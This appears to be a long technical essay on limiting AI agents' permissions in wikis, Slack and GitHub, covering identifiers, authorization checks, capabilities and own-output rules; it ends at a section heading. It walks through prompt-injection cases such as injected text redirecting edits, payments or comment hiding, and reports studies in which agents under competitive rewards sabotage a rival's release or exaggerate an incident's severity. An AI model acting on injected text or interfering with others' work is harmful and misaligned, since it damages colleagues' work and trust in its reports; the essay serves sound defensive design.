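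A sequential number such as 417 is unambiguous, but anyone who sees it can guess 416 and 418. A long random identifier prevents guessing. The usual kind, a version 4 UUID, has 32 hexadecimal digits containing 122 random bits. Not every long identifier is random. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) lists identifiers that agents see in deployed tools, and several kinds encode the time of creation. Someone who knows roughly when a message appeared already knows part of such an identifier.

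Software between the model and the wiki can also make up a handle, such as "h2", and keep a private table that maps it to page 417. Like a random UUID, this opaque handle reveals nothing about the page, but it works only in the session that created it. If the wiki used capabilities, the remedy Hardy proposed, it would let anyone holding a capability to edit the page do so, without looking up who they were.

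| Identifier | Who can produce a valid one | Who finds the object | Is having it enough? | If someone copies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable name | Anyone | The service, by searching | Only if the service checks no permissions | They learn that the page exists |
| Sequential number | Anyone who can count | The service | Only if the service checks no permissions | They learn little they couldn't guess |
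| Long random identifier | The service | The service | Only if the service checks no permissions | They can use it wherever a check is missing, often for years |
| Session handle | Software outside the model | The same software, from its table | Only if that software checks no permissions | They can try it in that session, but nowhere else |
| Capability | The system, or a holder who passes it on | The system | Yes | They have the access, if it is plain text |

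Who chooses the identifier also matters, because a model may base decisions on it. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* describes a test in which GPT-6 Sol had to select requests for human review. The model picked only requests whose identifiers matched at least one of two patterns, and none of the other 989. A sender who knew the patterns could avoid review if they could choose an identifier that matched neither, or resubmit the request until it received one.

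### Broken object-level authorization

Object identifiers caused security problems in web services long before agents used those services. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks broken object-level authorization first in its 2023 list of risks for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call a service. An attacker logs in normally, finds a request that contains an object's identifier, and replaces the identifier with one for someone else's object. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* gives an example in which the attacker changes `/shop1/financial_info` to `/shop2/financial_info`, and the service returns the other shop's finances because it doesn't check permissions.

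The flaw is common because, as ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* explains, servers often don't fully track what a client is doing and rely on the identifiers it sends. Quarkslab's medical assistant, in which a model passed along the patient number, had the same flaw. OWASP's *API1:2023 (Broken Object Level Authorization)* calls the attack easy and widespread, and requires a permission check wherever a service accepts an object's identifier and acts on the object, whether the identifier is a number, a UUID or any other string.

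Y-Security's *Insecure Direct Object Reference Prevention Cheat Sheet*, which reproduces OWASP's advice, shows a compact way to prevent access to other people's projects. The code looks for the requested project number only among the current user's projects, rather than among all projects. GitHub's *Insecure direct object reference* describes the same practice in GitHub's own code.

With a shared account, this fix can fail without any visible error because the "current user" is the assistant. When Chi asks for the reorganization plan, a correct search of the assistant's 100 documents finds it. A document store could therefore pass a standard test for broken object-level authorization and still give Chi the plan. To prevent this, the code has to search Chi's 10 documents instead.

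Random identifiers make guessing hopeless. If an identifier has b random bits, n objects exist, and an attacker makes q guesses, the chance of hitting at least one object is at most

q × n / 2^b.

If 1,000 pages had version 4 UUIDs, an attacker who made a billion guesses a second for a year would have less than one chance in 100 million billion of finding any of them. The attacker could find all 1,000 pages in 1,000 guesses if they were numbered sequentially.

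But an attacker who can find a copy of an identifier doesn't have to guess it. *Toxic Tokens* (Prynn, 2021) describes a shopping-list app in which anyone who supplies a list's UUID can read the list. This seems safe while users see only their own lists' UUIDs. Then the developers add a second interface that checks permissions before showing a list's contents, but not before showing the UUIDs of a user's lists, since nobody considers those sensitive. An attacker can collect UUIDs from the new interface and use them to read the lists through the old one. Prynn saw a real application fail this way.

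Prynn adds that engineers know to keep passwords out of logs but rarely think to remove identifiers, which usually don't expire. Sharing also becomes permanent, so if someone shares a grocery list and later reuses it for holiday presents, the people they shared it with can see what they are getting. Agents make leaks more likely because identifiers can appear in their tool results, logs and replies to a channel. Random identifiers are still worth having as a second layer, but they can't replace the permission check.

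### Confining the agent to a short list

A session handle can do more than prevent guessing. Suppose Chi asks the assistant to correct the date on the launch page:

1. Software outside the model searches the wiki for matching pages that Chi may edit, and finds three.
2. It assigns them the handles h1, h2 and h3, and records each page's real identifier in a table with Chi's name and an expiry time.
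3. The model receives the three handles and the pages' titles.
4. The model calls the edit tool with h2 and the new text.
5. The software looks up h2, checks again that Chi may edit that page, and calls the wiki with the real identifier.

If an email tells the assistant to edit page 418 during this task, the edit tool has no handle for that page unless it was one of the three. Handles can be short because the table provides this protection. A guess of h4 fails, and a guess of h3 reaches a page that Chi could edit anyway. If all sessions share one table, however, handles must be long enough to be hard to guess. With four-digit hexadecimal handles and 100 in use, 1,000 different guesses would have a nearly 80% chance of finding at least one.

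*SecureClaw* (2026) replaces protected values with handles, so an agent can pass a secret from one tool to another without reading it. The handles expire, and the software should reject any that are unknown or unauthorized. The agent sees little more than each handle, its type, its expiry time and whether the policy allowed a request.

Session handles leave at least two security gaps. An attacker can inject text that makes the assistant search for another page, which adds that page to the table. By repeating this, the attacker could reach all 200 pages that Chi may edit. Someone can also reuse a handle they see in a message. Suppose Ben asks about the reorganization plan in a shared thread, and the assistant's reply mentions the handle d4. Chi writes "Summarize d4." If the software checks only that d4 is in the thread's table, Chi gets the summary. The second permission check in step 5 prevents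 this if it uses the permissions of whoever is asking now.

### GitHub's temporary identifiers

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets an agent refer to an issue that does not exist yet. Its write job runs only after the agent has finished, so an agent that needs to create an issue and then comment on it has no issue number to use. The agent uses a temporary identifier that begins with `aw_` instead, and the write job replaces this with the real number once the issue exists.

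The gateway that records the agent's requests returns an identifier for each one, beginning with `so_`. According to GitHub, this identifier refers to the queued request, not the issue or comment the request may produce. The agent can use it to make one request depend on another. For instance, a comment announcing a new issue can wait until the job has created the issue. If the job fails to create the issue, the comment also fails, as does anything that depends on the comment. The job doesn't undo changes it has already made.

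Neither identifier gives the agent any permission. A temporary identifier doesn't show which repository the new issue will be in, so checking it early would achieve little. When an agent asks to place one issue under another, the write job first resolves any temporary identifiers and then checks that both issues are in the same permitted repository. It repeats this check if it has to retry later.

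Some identifiers need another check even when no model chose them. GitHub can open a "steering issue" where people guide an agent during a run, and later reuse that issue to report a failure. Before the software reuses it, GitHub requires the software to confirm that the issue number still refers to an open issue in the right repository, and not to a pull request. Otherwise, a garbled number could make the software overwrite an unrelated issue.

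### When the model gets an identifier wrong

A model has to reproduce an identifier character by character, and sometimes it makes one up. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on business software, has a separate category for this error. The category covers identifiers, names, timestamps and web addresses that appear neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent has read.

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (September 2025) advises developers to return names instead of technical identifiers where they can. Anthropic found that replacing UUIDs with meaningful names, or even with numbers starting from zero, significantly improved Claude's precision in retrieval tasks by reducing hallucinations. It gives no figure, and today's models may copy long strings more reliably. Some later calls still need the technical identifier, so Anthropic suggests letting the agent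 choose between a short and a detailed result. In its Slack example, the short result uses 72 tokens instead of 206 but omits the identifier needed to fetch a thread's replies.

This advice conflicts with the security argument for random identifiers when the assistant miscopies an identifier. If the wiki numbers its pages from 1 to 1,000, changing any one digit of 417 gives another real page, and the assistant edits that page instead. The same mistake in a UUID almost certainly matches nothing, so the wiki returns an error. Session handles such as h2, shown beside page titles, avoid most of the problem. They are easy to copy, and confusing h2 with h3 can affect only a page on the session's short list.

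When an agent uses the wrong page identifier, an error message is much better than a successful edit to the wrong page. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) evaluated 13 models and found that an argument with the right form but the wrong value raised the error rate by 22.0 percentage points overall, and by 44.7 points when the faulty call ran without an error. The language models used as judges detected only a fraction of the effect, so a company that relies on a second model to review its agent's work would probably miss many such mistakes.

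Models are also bad at tracking identifiers for their own operations. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents whose code had failed after making some of its intended changes. They confirmed 145 such cases in a sample from ten models and could determine the outcome in 143. In 30 of those, the agent's attempt to continue caused harm that remained at the end of the run, a rate of 24.6% after adjusting for how they drew the sample.

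Idempotency keys, like those ScopeGate requires, could prevent some of this harm. But when Trofimov and Novikov had a model supply the keys, it issued a new one for the same operation, and they detected no reduction in harm. That pilot covered only 17 episodes and one model, but it supports ScopeGate's rule that the key must come from trusted software.

### What an approver needs to see

If the screen shows only a handle, a person who approves the assistant's actions has even less information about the target than the model does. Suppose Ana has to approve changes to the launch page and sees a request to edit "h2". Ana can't tell whether "h2" is the launch page or the payroll page, and a UUID wouldn't help.

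The software should therefore look up the handle outside the model and show what it found:

| What the model sends | What Ana should see |
|---|---|
| Target: h2 | Launch page |
| | Owner: Ben |
| | Location: Marketing / Spring launch |
| New text: "May 11" | Changes the launch date from May 4 to May 11 |

The page's title, owner and location have to come from the wiki's records. If the model writes the description, injected text can make it describe the payroll page as the launch page. The owner and location are needed because an attacker could create a second page titled "Launch page". The software should also save the page's real identifier with the approval and refuse the edit if h2 refers to a different page by the time the edit runs.

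Clear permission screens don't help much if nobody reads them. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) points out that people accept the vast majority of permission prompts. The system it describes instead uses software to check where each sensitive value came from.

### ToolFence's rule about sources

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to BillPay, and injected text names a different recipient, Mallory. The agent calls the right tool with the right amount, so a check on tool names finds nothing wrong. ScopeGate would compare the recipient with a fixed list written by the operator. ToolFence works out what to permit for each task:

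1. Before the agent reads any outside material, a separate model receives only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. It writes a plan that lists the permitted tools and says where each sensitive argument must come from.
2. A sensitive value has to appear in the request itself or in the output of a particular tool. For "pay the recipient named in the December bill", the plan would require the recipient to come from reading that file. The agent can choose other arguments freely.
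3. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary software checks the tool, the stage of the task, the source of each sensitive value and how many uses remain. It rejects Mallory because the user named BillPay.
4. If the plan left out a step the task needs, another isolated model decides whether to add it. The agent then has to propose the call again, and the software checks its values as before.

For each sensitive argument k, with S(k) as the set of values from its permitted source, the rule is

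value(k) ∈ S(k).

For Chi's correction, S(page) could be the pages that the wiki search returned. This would block a page number that came from an email. It would also block most invented or miscopied numbers, because they wouldn't appear in the search results. It wouldn't stop the model from choosing the wrong search result, and it wouldn't help if an attacker could edit the source itself, such as the December bill.

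Li and colleagues tested this rule with AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplaces that pairs user tasks with attackers' goals. They compared the tool calls that the task and the attack required in each pair. In 524 of the 629 pairs, the attack needed a tool that the user's task didn't. In another 85, the attack used only the task's tools but with different arguments, such as another recipient. The remaining 20 pairs fitted neither group. Filtering by tool name reduced attacks in the first group much more than in the second. With the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut the overall attack success rate from 21.2% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%.

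Two competing defences also reached zero on AgentDojo, so a harder test is more informative. Li and colleagues removed parts of ToolFence one at a time and ran Llama 3.3 70B on Agent Security Bench, with malicious text in tool results and in the agent's memory:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
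| Without checks on sensitive values | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| Without steps added during the task | 4.8% | 35.8% |

The checks on sensitive values provide much of the protection and barely reduce the number of completed tasks. Adding steps during the task keeps the system usable. The models in these tests are well behind today's best, against which fewer attacks would probably succeed even without any defence, so the differences between versions matter more than the absolute rates.

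In a separate experiment, the full set of checks accepted all 227 legitimate calls and 5 of 285 unauthorized ones. All five came from one banking task in which the user's own request described the attacker's account as belonging to a "new landlord". The value satisfied the rule because it came from a permitted source. ToolFence can't distinguish an account the user chose from one that somebody tricked the user into entering.

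ToolFence did worst against attacks that unfold over many steps. An attacker can spread text across search results, emails and calendar entries so that a harmful action looks necessary for the job. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of such attacks, 29.4% still succeeded with Qwen3-max, down from 76.3%. Attackers planted fake options that the agent took for legitimate next steps, and the reviewing model sometimes granted permissions that were too broad.

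### Keeping the reference and the permission together

ToolFence calls its permits "capabilities", but the checking software keeps them as records and the agent never holds them. Hardy's capabilities belong to an older line of research based on the idea that a program should receive the reference to an object and the permission to use it as one thing.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) makes this case by comparing capabilities with access control lists, in which each object has a list of who may use it. With such lists, a program gets an object's name separately from the permission to use it. When Chi asks for an edit, Chi's message supplies the page's name and the assistant's token supplies the permission. Nothing connects the two, so the assistant can use its own permission on any page Chi names. If Chi had to provide a reference that included Chi's permission,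 Chi couldn't direct the assistant to a page that Chi wasn't allowed to edit.

They identify a second cause of confused deputies, which they call ambient authority: authority that a program uses without selecting it. Hardy's compiler opened files this way. With capabilities, it would have held one reference for its own records and received another from the user for the debugging output, and it could have used each for its proper purpose.

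A capability can be revoked if it is granted through an intermediary, which is how Miller and colleagues answer the common objection that it can't be. Chi gives the assistant a reference to a small program that forwards each edit to the launch page, and Chi keeps a switch that turns the forwarding off. Once it is off, the reference no longer does anything for the assistant or for any agent that received it from the assistant, even though they still have it. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that earlier "proofs" that capability systems could not revoke access overlooked programs like this one because they considered only the arrangement of access rights.

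If a capability is a secret string in a language model's context, the model can post it in a channel, and anyone who reads it can use it. Most of the systems that Miller and colleagues describe prevent this because the operating system or programming language keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data, so a program can't print one out and send it to a stranger. The exceptions are password capability systems, such as Amoeba, in which a capability is a string of bits that a program can copy like any other data. A link that lets anyone who has it edit a document works the same way, and it has all the problems that Prynn found with UUIDs. It is safer for software outside the model to hold the capability and give the model a session handle for it.

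Holders should also be able to weaken a capability before passing it on. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this principle to agents and cites macaroons, which are credentials that any holder can add restrictions to but nobody can remove restrictions from. Chi could take a credential for 200 pages, add "only page 417" and "only until 3 p.m.", and give the result to the assistant. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes binding delegated capabilities to a purpose as well.

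Critics doubt that capability systems work outside research. Gutmann (2015), replying on a cryptography mailing list, accused *Capability Myths Demolished* of picking its examples carefully and proposing theoretical solutions that don't have to work in practice. The criticism is partly fair for workplace agents, since Slack, GitHub and most wikis rely on accounts and permission lists, which a company using them can't change. But the company can approximate a capability system by using a token that names one page and one action.

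A program that holds several capabilities can still use the wrong one. Miller and colleagues compare a careless program to a person who tries every key on the ring until a door opens, and recommend labelling each key with its purpose on receipt. A model that serves a whole channel may have handles from several people in its context. If Ana and Chi each give the assistant a page to work on, injected text could lead it to use Ana's page for Chi's task. The software therefore has to keep the labels in its table, so that it can refuse to use Ana's handle when Chi is the requester.

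## Limiting edits to the agent's own outputs

A company can protect its employees' work by letting an agent change or delete only things the agent created. This own-output rule doesn't restrict what the agent reads or what new things it makes. If E is the set of objects the shared account may edit and C is the set it created, the agent may change only objects in both sets:

editable = E ∩ C.

The rule cuts the number of wiki pages the invented company's assistant can change from 1,000 to 50. If an attacker injects an instruction to change a page that Ben wrote, the edit fails regardless of how the instruction is worded or who started the task.

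### One account, three colleagues

The agent's "own" outputs are all the pages its account created, whoever requested them. The assistant created 50 pages, 20 for Chi and 30 for other people. Under the basic rule, Chi can ask it to rewrite any of those 30, including pages that the wiki wouldn't let Chi edit directly. The rule therefore reduces Chi's excess access but doesn't eliminate it.

The software around the model can reduce it further by recording the requester whenever the assistant creates a page. It then allows a change only if the same person is asking. If Chi may edit 200 of the wiki's pages, the options compare as follows:

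| Check | Pages the assistant can change for Chi |
|---|---|
| The account's permissions only | 1,000 |
| The account's and Chi's permissions | 200 |
| Own-output rule | 50 |
| Own-output rule, with the requester recorded | 20 |

Those 20 pages may not all be among the 200, because Chi may have lost access to some since asking for them. The software should therefore check Chi's current permissions as well. It also needs a way to transfer pages to someone else, because otherwise nobody could ask for changes to a former employee's pages.

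### Services that compare authors

The simplest way to enforce the rule is to use a service that already enforces it. Slack lets an app update only messages posted by the account its token belongs to, and returns the error `cant_update_message` for other people's messages. Slack checks the token against its own record of the author, so nothing in the model's context can affect the result. The call fails even if someone tricks the assistant into trying to "correct" Ana's message.

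The protection depends on which token the app uses. If an app has Ana's user token, its "own" messages are everything Ana has posted. Slack's check would then protect Ben's and Chi's messages from the app, but not Ana's. The service also has to record who wrote each message, and Teams, for one, did not distinguish a user's messages from those an app sent in the user's name.

Roam, another workplace chat service, applies a version of the rule to each person. According to Roam's *Update a message*, a personal access token always posts through its owner's bot and can edit only that bot's messages. If the invented company worked this way, Chi's bot couldn't rewrite a message from Ana's bot. But the company would have three bots instead of one, and none could continue another's work.

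Google Drive's `drive.file` scope resembles the own-output rule but covers more. Google describes it as covering only the specific files "you use with this app", whereas the full `drive` scope covers all of a person's files. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers to replace the full scope with the narrower one. *Google Drive builtin app verification*, a thread on the forum for the file-copying program rclone, quotes Google's longer definition, which also includes existing files that the user opens with the app or shares through its file picker.

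If Ana opens the team's budget with an agent that has this scope, the agent can change or delete the budget even though it didn't create it. Files that nobody has selected stay out of reach, and a person, not the model, selects them. This is a reasonable compromise, though each file someone selects adds to what a misdirected agent could damage. Google's *DriveScopes* also lists a scope that covers only an app's own configuration data. That comes closer to limiting an agent to its own outputs, but colleagues don't keep shared documents in configuration data.

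GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, has a similar exception. It can push code to only one branch, a separate line of work within a repository. This is usually a new branch that GitHub creates for the agent, with a name that starts with `copilot/`. But if someone mentions the agent on an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch, which may contain a colleague's work. Only people with write access to the repository can start the agent, and GitHub doesn't show it comments from anyone else. A colleague with write access can therefore bring the agent into existing work without asking the person who wrote that work.

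### Hidden markers

Checking the author isn't enough when many automated tasks post through one account. A workflow that writes daily status reports could overwrite a comment from a workflow that sorts bug reports. GitHub Agentic Workflows distinguishes their outputs by adding a hidden marker with the workflow's identifier to the text of everything a workflow creates.

One of the options that GitHub documents, `replace-older-comments`, checks both the author and the marker. Suppose a workflow posts test results on a pull request after every change. With this option on, the job that has write permission looks for comments on that pull request that meet two conditions:

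author(comment) = the account the workflow runs under, and

marker(comment) = this workflow's marker.

It updates the newest match and adds a new link to the run that produced it. If nothing matches, it posts a new comment. Checking the author excludes comments where someone else copied the marker, and checking the marker excludes comments from other workflows. The agent can't add a marker itself, because GitHub removes hidden comments from the text the agent supplies. Custom jobs that post to GitHub directly don't add markers automatically, so this check can't recognize their comments as the workflow's own.

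Another option, `close-older-issues`, is meant for recurring reports. After a workflow creates a new issue, the job searches for open issues with the same marker, closes up to ten of them and comments on each with a link to the new one. If the new issue can't be created, the job leaves the older ones open, so a failed run doesn't leave the project without a current report.

In early 2026 this option closed an issue that belonged to a different workflow, with no attacker involved. GitHub's *fix* (2026) records two causes. First, several workflows called the same reusable workflow, and the marker contained the reusable workflow's identifier instead of the caller's, so each caller appeared to own the others' issues. Second, GitHub's search matched parts of longer identifiers, so a search for `gh-aw-internal-gemini-cli` also found issues from `gh-aw-internal-gemini-cli-web-search`. GitHub added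 a second marker that identifies the caller, and the software now checks the text of each search result for an exact match.

People can forge markers too. Phlogistique (2026), in *Trust only our own comments for the state marker*, describes such a flaw in a tool that updates a chain of dependent pull requests. When a merge conflict interrupted the tool, it saved its progress in a hidden marker in a comment, and it later read the marker to resume. It accepted markers from any comment, so on a public repository an attacker could have done the following:

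1. The attacker pushes harmful code to their own copy of the repository. GitHub makes that code reachable from the original repository through its identifier.
2. The attacker posts a comment with a marker that contains this identifier and the right base branch.
3. When the tool resumes, it reads the attacker's marker, merges the harmful code into the branch and pushes the result with its own token.

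The same flaw could cause trouble by accident, because hidden comments survive when someone quotes a message in a reply. The tool used the newest marker it found, so a quotation could make it use an outdated one. To fix this, the tool now ignores markers in messages that its own account didn't post. If a project later switches the tool to another account, it also ignores its old markers and stops instead of resuming.

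GitHub says `close-older-issues` searches by marker but doesn't mention a check on the author. If there is no such check, and someone copies a report's source text into their own issue, the next run could close that issue. They can reopen it, so the damage is small, but skipping the author check would be dangerous for an option that deleted things.

A missing marker is much less dangerous than a forged one, because it only stops the software from changing something. Some tools use this deliberately. github-actions-annotations-reporter's *issue format* explains that the tool leaves alone any issue that lacks the marker, so a user can take over an issue by deleting the marker. GitHub's *Ephemerals* describes a more convenient version for issues that close automatically on a set date, where anyone can keep an issue open by unticking a checkbox in it.

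### Lists of editable items

Trusted software can also give the agent a list of items it may change. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, an agent with the `"*"` target setting, which lets the model choose the target, can ask to update a comment by giving its number. The write job refuses the request unless that number is on a list called `allows-comment-ids`. If the developer hasn't set up a list, the job refuses every such request. GitHub tells developers to fill the list from trusted data, such as the output of an earlier step, not from anything the agent wrote.

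A list is more flexible than a marker, but it doesn't show who created the items on it. A developer can list a person's comment, by mistake or on purpose, and the job will let the agent change that comment if the token allows it. The earlier step has to look up each comment's author to apply the own-output rule. For the wiki, trusted software would list the 50 pages the assistant created, or Chi's 20, before the model starts work. This is safer than putting markers in the pages because other people can edit a page's text but not the list.

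### Adding without editing

The strictest version lets an agent add material but never change it, even if the agent wrote it. GitHub Agentic Workflows can apply this rule to its status comments. By default, a workflow posts a comment when it starts and later edits that comment to show the result. With `append-only-comments` switched on, it posts the result as a new comment, so readers see both comments in order.

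An agent with permission to update an issue's text adds to the end by default, but its request can specify the `replace` mode, which overwrites all the existing text. Developers can limit updates to issues with a certain label or title prefix, but neither proves that the agent created the issue. A company that wants an agent only to add text therefore has to block the other modes itself or give the agent only a tool for posting comments.

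Append-only agents produce clutter. A workflow that runs every day for a month leaves 30 comments, most of them out of date, and a correction may appear far below the mistake. GitHub's `hide-older-comments` option collapses a workflow's earlier comments without deleting them. Developers can also list other workflows whose comments it should collapse, and those comments then count as the agent's own for this purpose.

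### Hiding other people's comments

GitHub Agentic Workflows has a separate action, `hide-comment`, that lets an agent choose individual comments to collapse. This action has weaker limits than the options for updating comments. By default, the write job checks that the comment belongs to the issue, pull request or discussion that started the run. GitHub requires this check to compare the kind of item as well as its number, because an issue and a discussion can have the same number. The job does not have to check who wrote the comment, and developers cannot restrict the action by label or title prefix.

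Suppose Ben warns in a comment that a proposed change would delete customer data. Injected text elsewhere in the thread could get the agent to hide his warning as "off topic". The default cap would let the agent hide four more comments in the same run. Developers can limit the reasons an agent may give for hiding a comment, but an attacker can use any reason that is still allowed. Moderators can restore the comments if they notice that they were hidden.

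This action is largely for hiding other people's spam and abuse, so an author check would defeat its purpose. It makes sense to give the action only to workflows that moderate discussions. A workflow that only needs to hide its own older comments can use `hide-older-comments`.

### Effects on six kinds of harm

The own-output rule helps more against some kinds of harm than others. The table compares it with a rule that only lets the agent add material, assuming software outside the model enforces both.

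| Harm | Own-output rule | Adding only |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting colleagues' work | Reduces it | Prevents it |
| Deleting colleagues' pages | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| Leaking restricted information | No effect | No effect |
| Misleading new posts | No effect | No effect |
| Spam | No effect | No effect, and more clutter |
| Changing earlier output that people rely on | No effect | Prevents it |

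The rule protects the 950 pages that people created, but not the text that people add to pages the assistant created. If the assistant creates a page for Ana, and Ben then spends an afternoon improving it, the wiki still lists the assistant as the page's creator, so the assistant can overwrite Ben's text without breaking the rule. The software could prevent this by limiting the assistant to a marked section of the page, as GitHub's `replace-island` mode does for issues. It could also refuse to replace a page if a person was the last to edit it.

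Deletion is easier to control, because the software only has to check who created the whole object. But it has to check a record of the creator, not the object's name. Under GitHub's rules for branches, the write job by default adds random characters to the name of each branch an agent creates, so the name can't match an existing one. Developers can disable this and enable `recreate-ref`, which force-deletes any existing branch of the same name. If the agent then picks the name of a colleague's branch, the job deletes that branch.

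An agent limited to editing its own outputs can still delete them. In Slack, the permission that lets an app post messages also lets it delete those messages, so the company doesn't have to grant the agent anything extra. After an attack, the agent could delete the message that an investigator most needs to see. The company should therefore keep its own copy of everything the agent posts.

Limiting edits to the agent's own outputs doesn't prevent leaks, because the agent can put what it reads into a new output. The agent wrote the GitLost comment itself, so this limit would not have blocked it.

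Misleading posts are new outputs too, like the phishing message that Beede got an agent to post to a whole company. The rule may even make one kind of misleading post more likely. If the assistant can't correct the date on the launch page, it may create a second launch page with the new date, and employees searching the wiki will find both. GitHub's default footer on an agent's posts gives the workflow's name and a link to the run, so readers can see where a post came from but not whether it is true.

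Limiting an agent to editing its own outputs doesn't limit spam, because the agent owns everything it creates. If it owns 50 pages and injected text gets it to create 500 more, it can then edit all 550. Limits on new posts, such as GitHub's caps, control spam better. GitHub also allows at most 10 mentions of other users and 50 links in each comment. Having a workflow replace its old comment reduces accidental clutter, since 30 runs leave one comment instead of 30.

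The last harm in the table is the easiest to overlook, because the rule permits it. Suppose the assistant created a page for Ana that explains the company's refund policy, and the support team now follows it. Injected text could get the assistant to raise the refund limit on the page from $50 to $500. The rule allows the edit because the assistant created the page, and the support team starts paying larger refunds. Recording who requested each page helps somewhat, because text injected during Chi's task then can't change a page created for Ana, but it doesn't help if Ana started the task.

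Readers may not notice when an agent edits its own message. Slack normally adds an "edited" label when an app changes a message's text, but not if the app updates the message using blocks, the format for structured messages with features such as buttons. An assistant that posts its answers in blocks could therefore change Monday's answer on Thursday with no visible sign. Slack's *modifying messages* adds that an update can't move a message, so the new text would appear where the original was, above any replies to it.

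An agent on GitHub can review a pull request and ask for changes, which can block the merge. With `supersede-older-reviews` on, the write job dismisses the workflow's earlier blocking reviews after the agent posts a new review that raises no problems. This is convenient when the programmer has fixed the code. But if text hidden in the pull request tricks the agent into finding no problems, the write job also dismisses the agent's earlier objection. The option is off by default, and GitHub recommends that automated reviewers only comment, so that merging never depends on them.

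A company can reduce this risk by treating an output as finished once people start to use it. The software could let the assistant correct a new page freely for an hour and then require approval for further changes. The wiki should also keep old versions and show readers when the assistant last changed a page.

### Proposals instead of edits

The rule also blocks useful work. The launch page belongs to Ben, so the assistant can't correct its date for Chi, even if Chi has permission to edit the page directly. The assistant can't edit the other 949 pages that people created either. Fixing small errors across a wiki is a good task for an agent, but this rule limits the agent to pages it wrote.

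The assistant can propose a change instead:

1. Chi asks the assistant to correct the launch date from May 4 to May 11.
2. The assistant creates a suggestion that contains the old text, the new text and Chi's name. The suggestion is a new object, so the rule allows it.
3. The software sends the suggestion to Ben, who owns the page.
4. Ben accepts it, and the wiki makes the change with Ben's permissions.

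The assistant never uses its own permission to edit the page, so Chi can't borrow that permission. Many programmers already work this way. GitHub recommends that agents propose changes to code or documentation as pull requests for people to review. If an organization doesn't let automated workflows open pull requests, the agent can put its suggested changes in an issue or comment for someone to apply by hand.

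Proposals take time to review, and people may accept them as readily as they accept permission prompts. A harmful change would then go through with a real person's permissions. If Chi asks the agent to put the new date on 40 pages, grouping the suggestions by owner would help. The service also has to enforce the review. GitHub warns that a request for review can succeed even if the repository's rules don't require a person's approval, so an administrator has to set that requirement separately.

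If a page changes often, as the launch page does, Ben could give the assistant standing permission by adding the page to its list of editable pages. The assistant could then change 51 pages instead of 50. As with Google's file picker, a person would have chosen the extra page, and Ben could remove it from the list after the launch.

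## What tests show about violations and defences

An agent can misuse its permissions even when nobody has attacked it, and researchers have begun to measure how often this happens and which checks prevent it. Some studies count actions that changed something, while others count tool calls that a model wrote but no software ran. Unexecuted calls show how often a check would be needed, but measuring what gets past the check requires executed actions.

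### Interfering with a colleague's work

*Permitted but Unauthorized*, published in November 2026, counts executed actions. It compares two sets: P, everything that an agent's credentials permit, and D, the part of P that someone has assigned to the agent. A violation is an action that changes something and falls in the gap between them:

action ∈ P − D.

This gap can exist even when nobody has excess access, for example when Chi is allowed to edit 200 wiki pages but has asked the assistant to correct only one.

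In the main experiment, two agents running the same model each prepare a software release. Each agent's written assignment covers only its own release, but its role also lets it cancel or restart the other agent's jobs. Both need machines from one limited pool and have 12 rounds to finish. The design always leaves a legitimate way to finish, and in simulation an agent that played perfectly could do so by round 9 or 10 without touching the other's work. But in the actual runs, the agent that started behind didn't finish its release in any of the 1,247 episodes, so the results don't show that it passed up a legitimate way to finish that it could have managed.

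The experiment varied whether the agents competed, whether their list of possible actions included interfering with the other release, and whether the list stated what that would achieve. Under competition, the reward was

50 + (own score − other agent's score) / 2.

An agent that scored 0 while its rival scored 100 would receive nothing, but it could raise its reward to 50 by ruining the rival's release. The table shows how many of the 52 episodes for each combination had a violation.

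| Reward | Interfering action | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed with its effect | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed with its effect | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the interference tool in every episode, so permissions can't explain the differences in violation rates. Stating the effect under competition raised the violation rate for all three models. Competition without that statement had a clear effect only on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A designer can therefore reduce violations by not suggesting other people's items to an agent as targets, but this won't prevent all of them. In an earlier, smaller test with security incidents, GLM-5 committed one violation in ten episodes when the action was unlisted, although the paper's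 text reports none.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, committed no violations in 100 episodes, while Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each committed violations in 9 of 10 episodes of the hardest incident test. But the newer models mostly explained their refusals by citing harm or fairness, and much less often by citing who owned the work, so they might still touch a colleague's work when doing so looks harmless.

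The study then tested two defences in a repaired version of the incident test, where two agents had to share one escalation slot and both could meet their deadlines. One defence was a monitor, ordinary software that refused any action on an incident not assigned to the caller. The other was a smaller model that judged each call before it ran. Both stopped every violation, but the monitor was certain to do so because it enforced the same rule that defined a violation. The effect on deadlines is more informative. Without a defence, one agent made the other miss its deadline in 15 of 40 episodes with Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 40 with DeepSeek. With the monitor, this never happened, and both agents finished in all 40 episodes with each model, up from 16 with Sonnet 4.5 and 21 with DeepSeek.

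Agents could still cause harm without breaking the rules. An agent could exaggerate the severity of its own incident to take the slot, and neither defence flagged this because the incident belonged to that agent. In one episode with the judging model, this made the other agent miss its deadline.

### Overstepping in ordinary tasks

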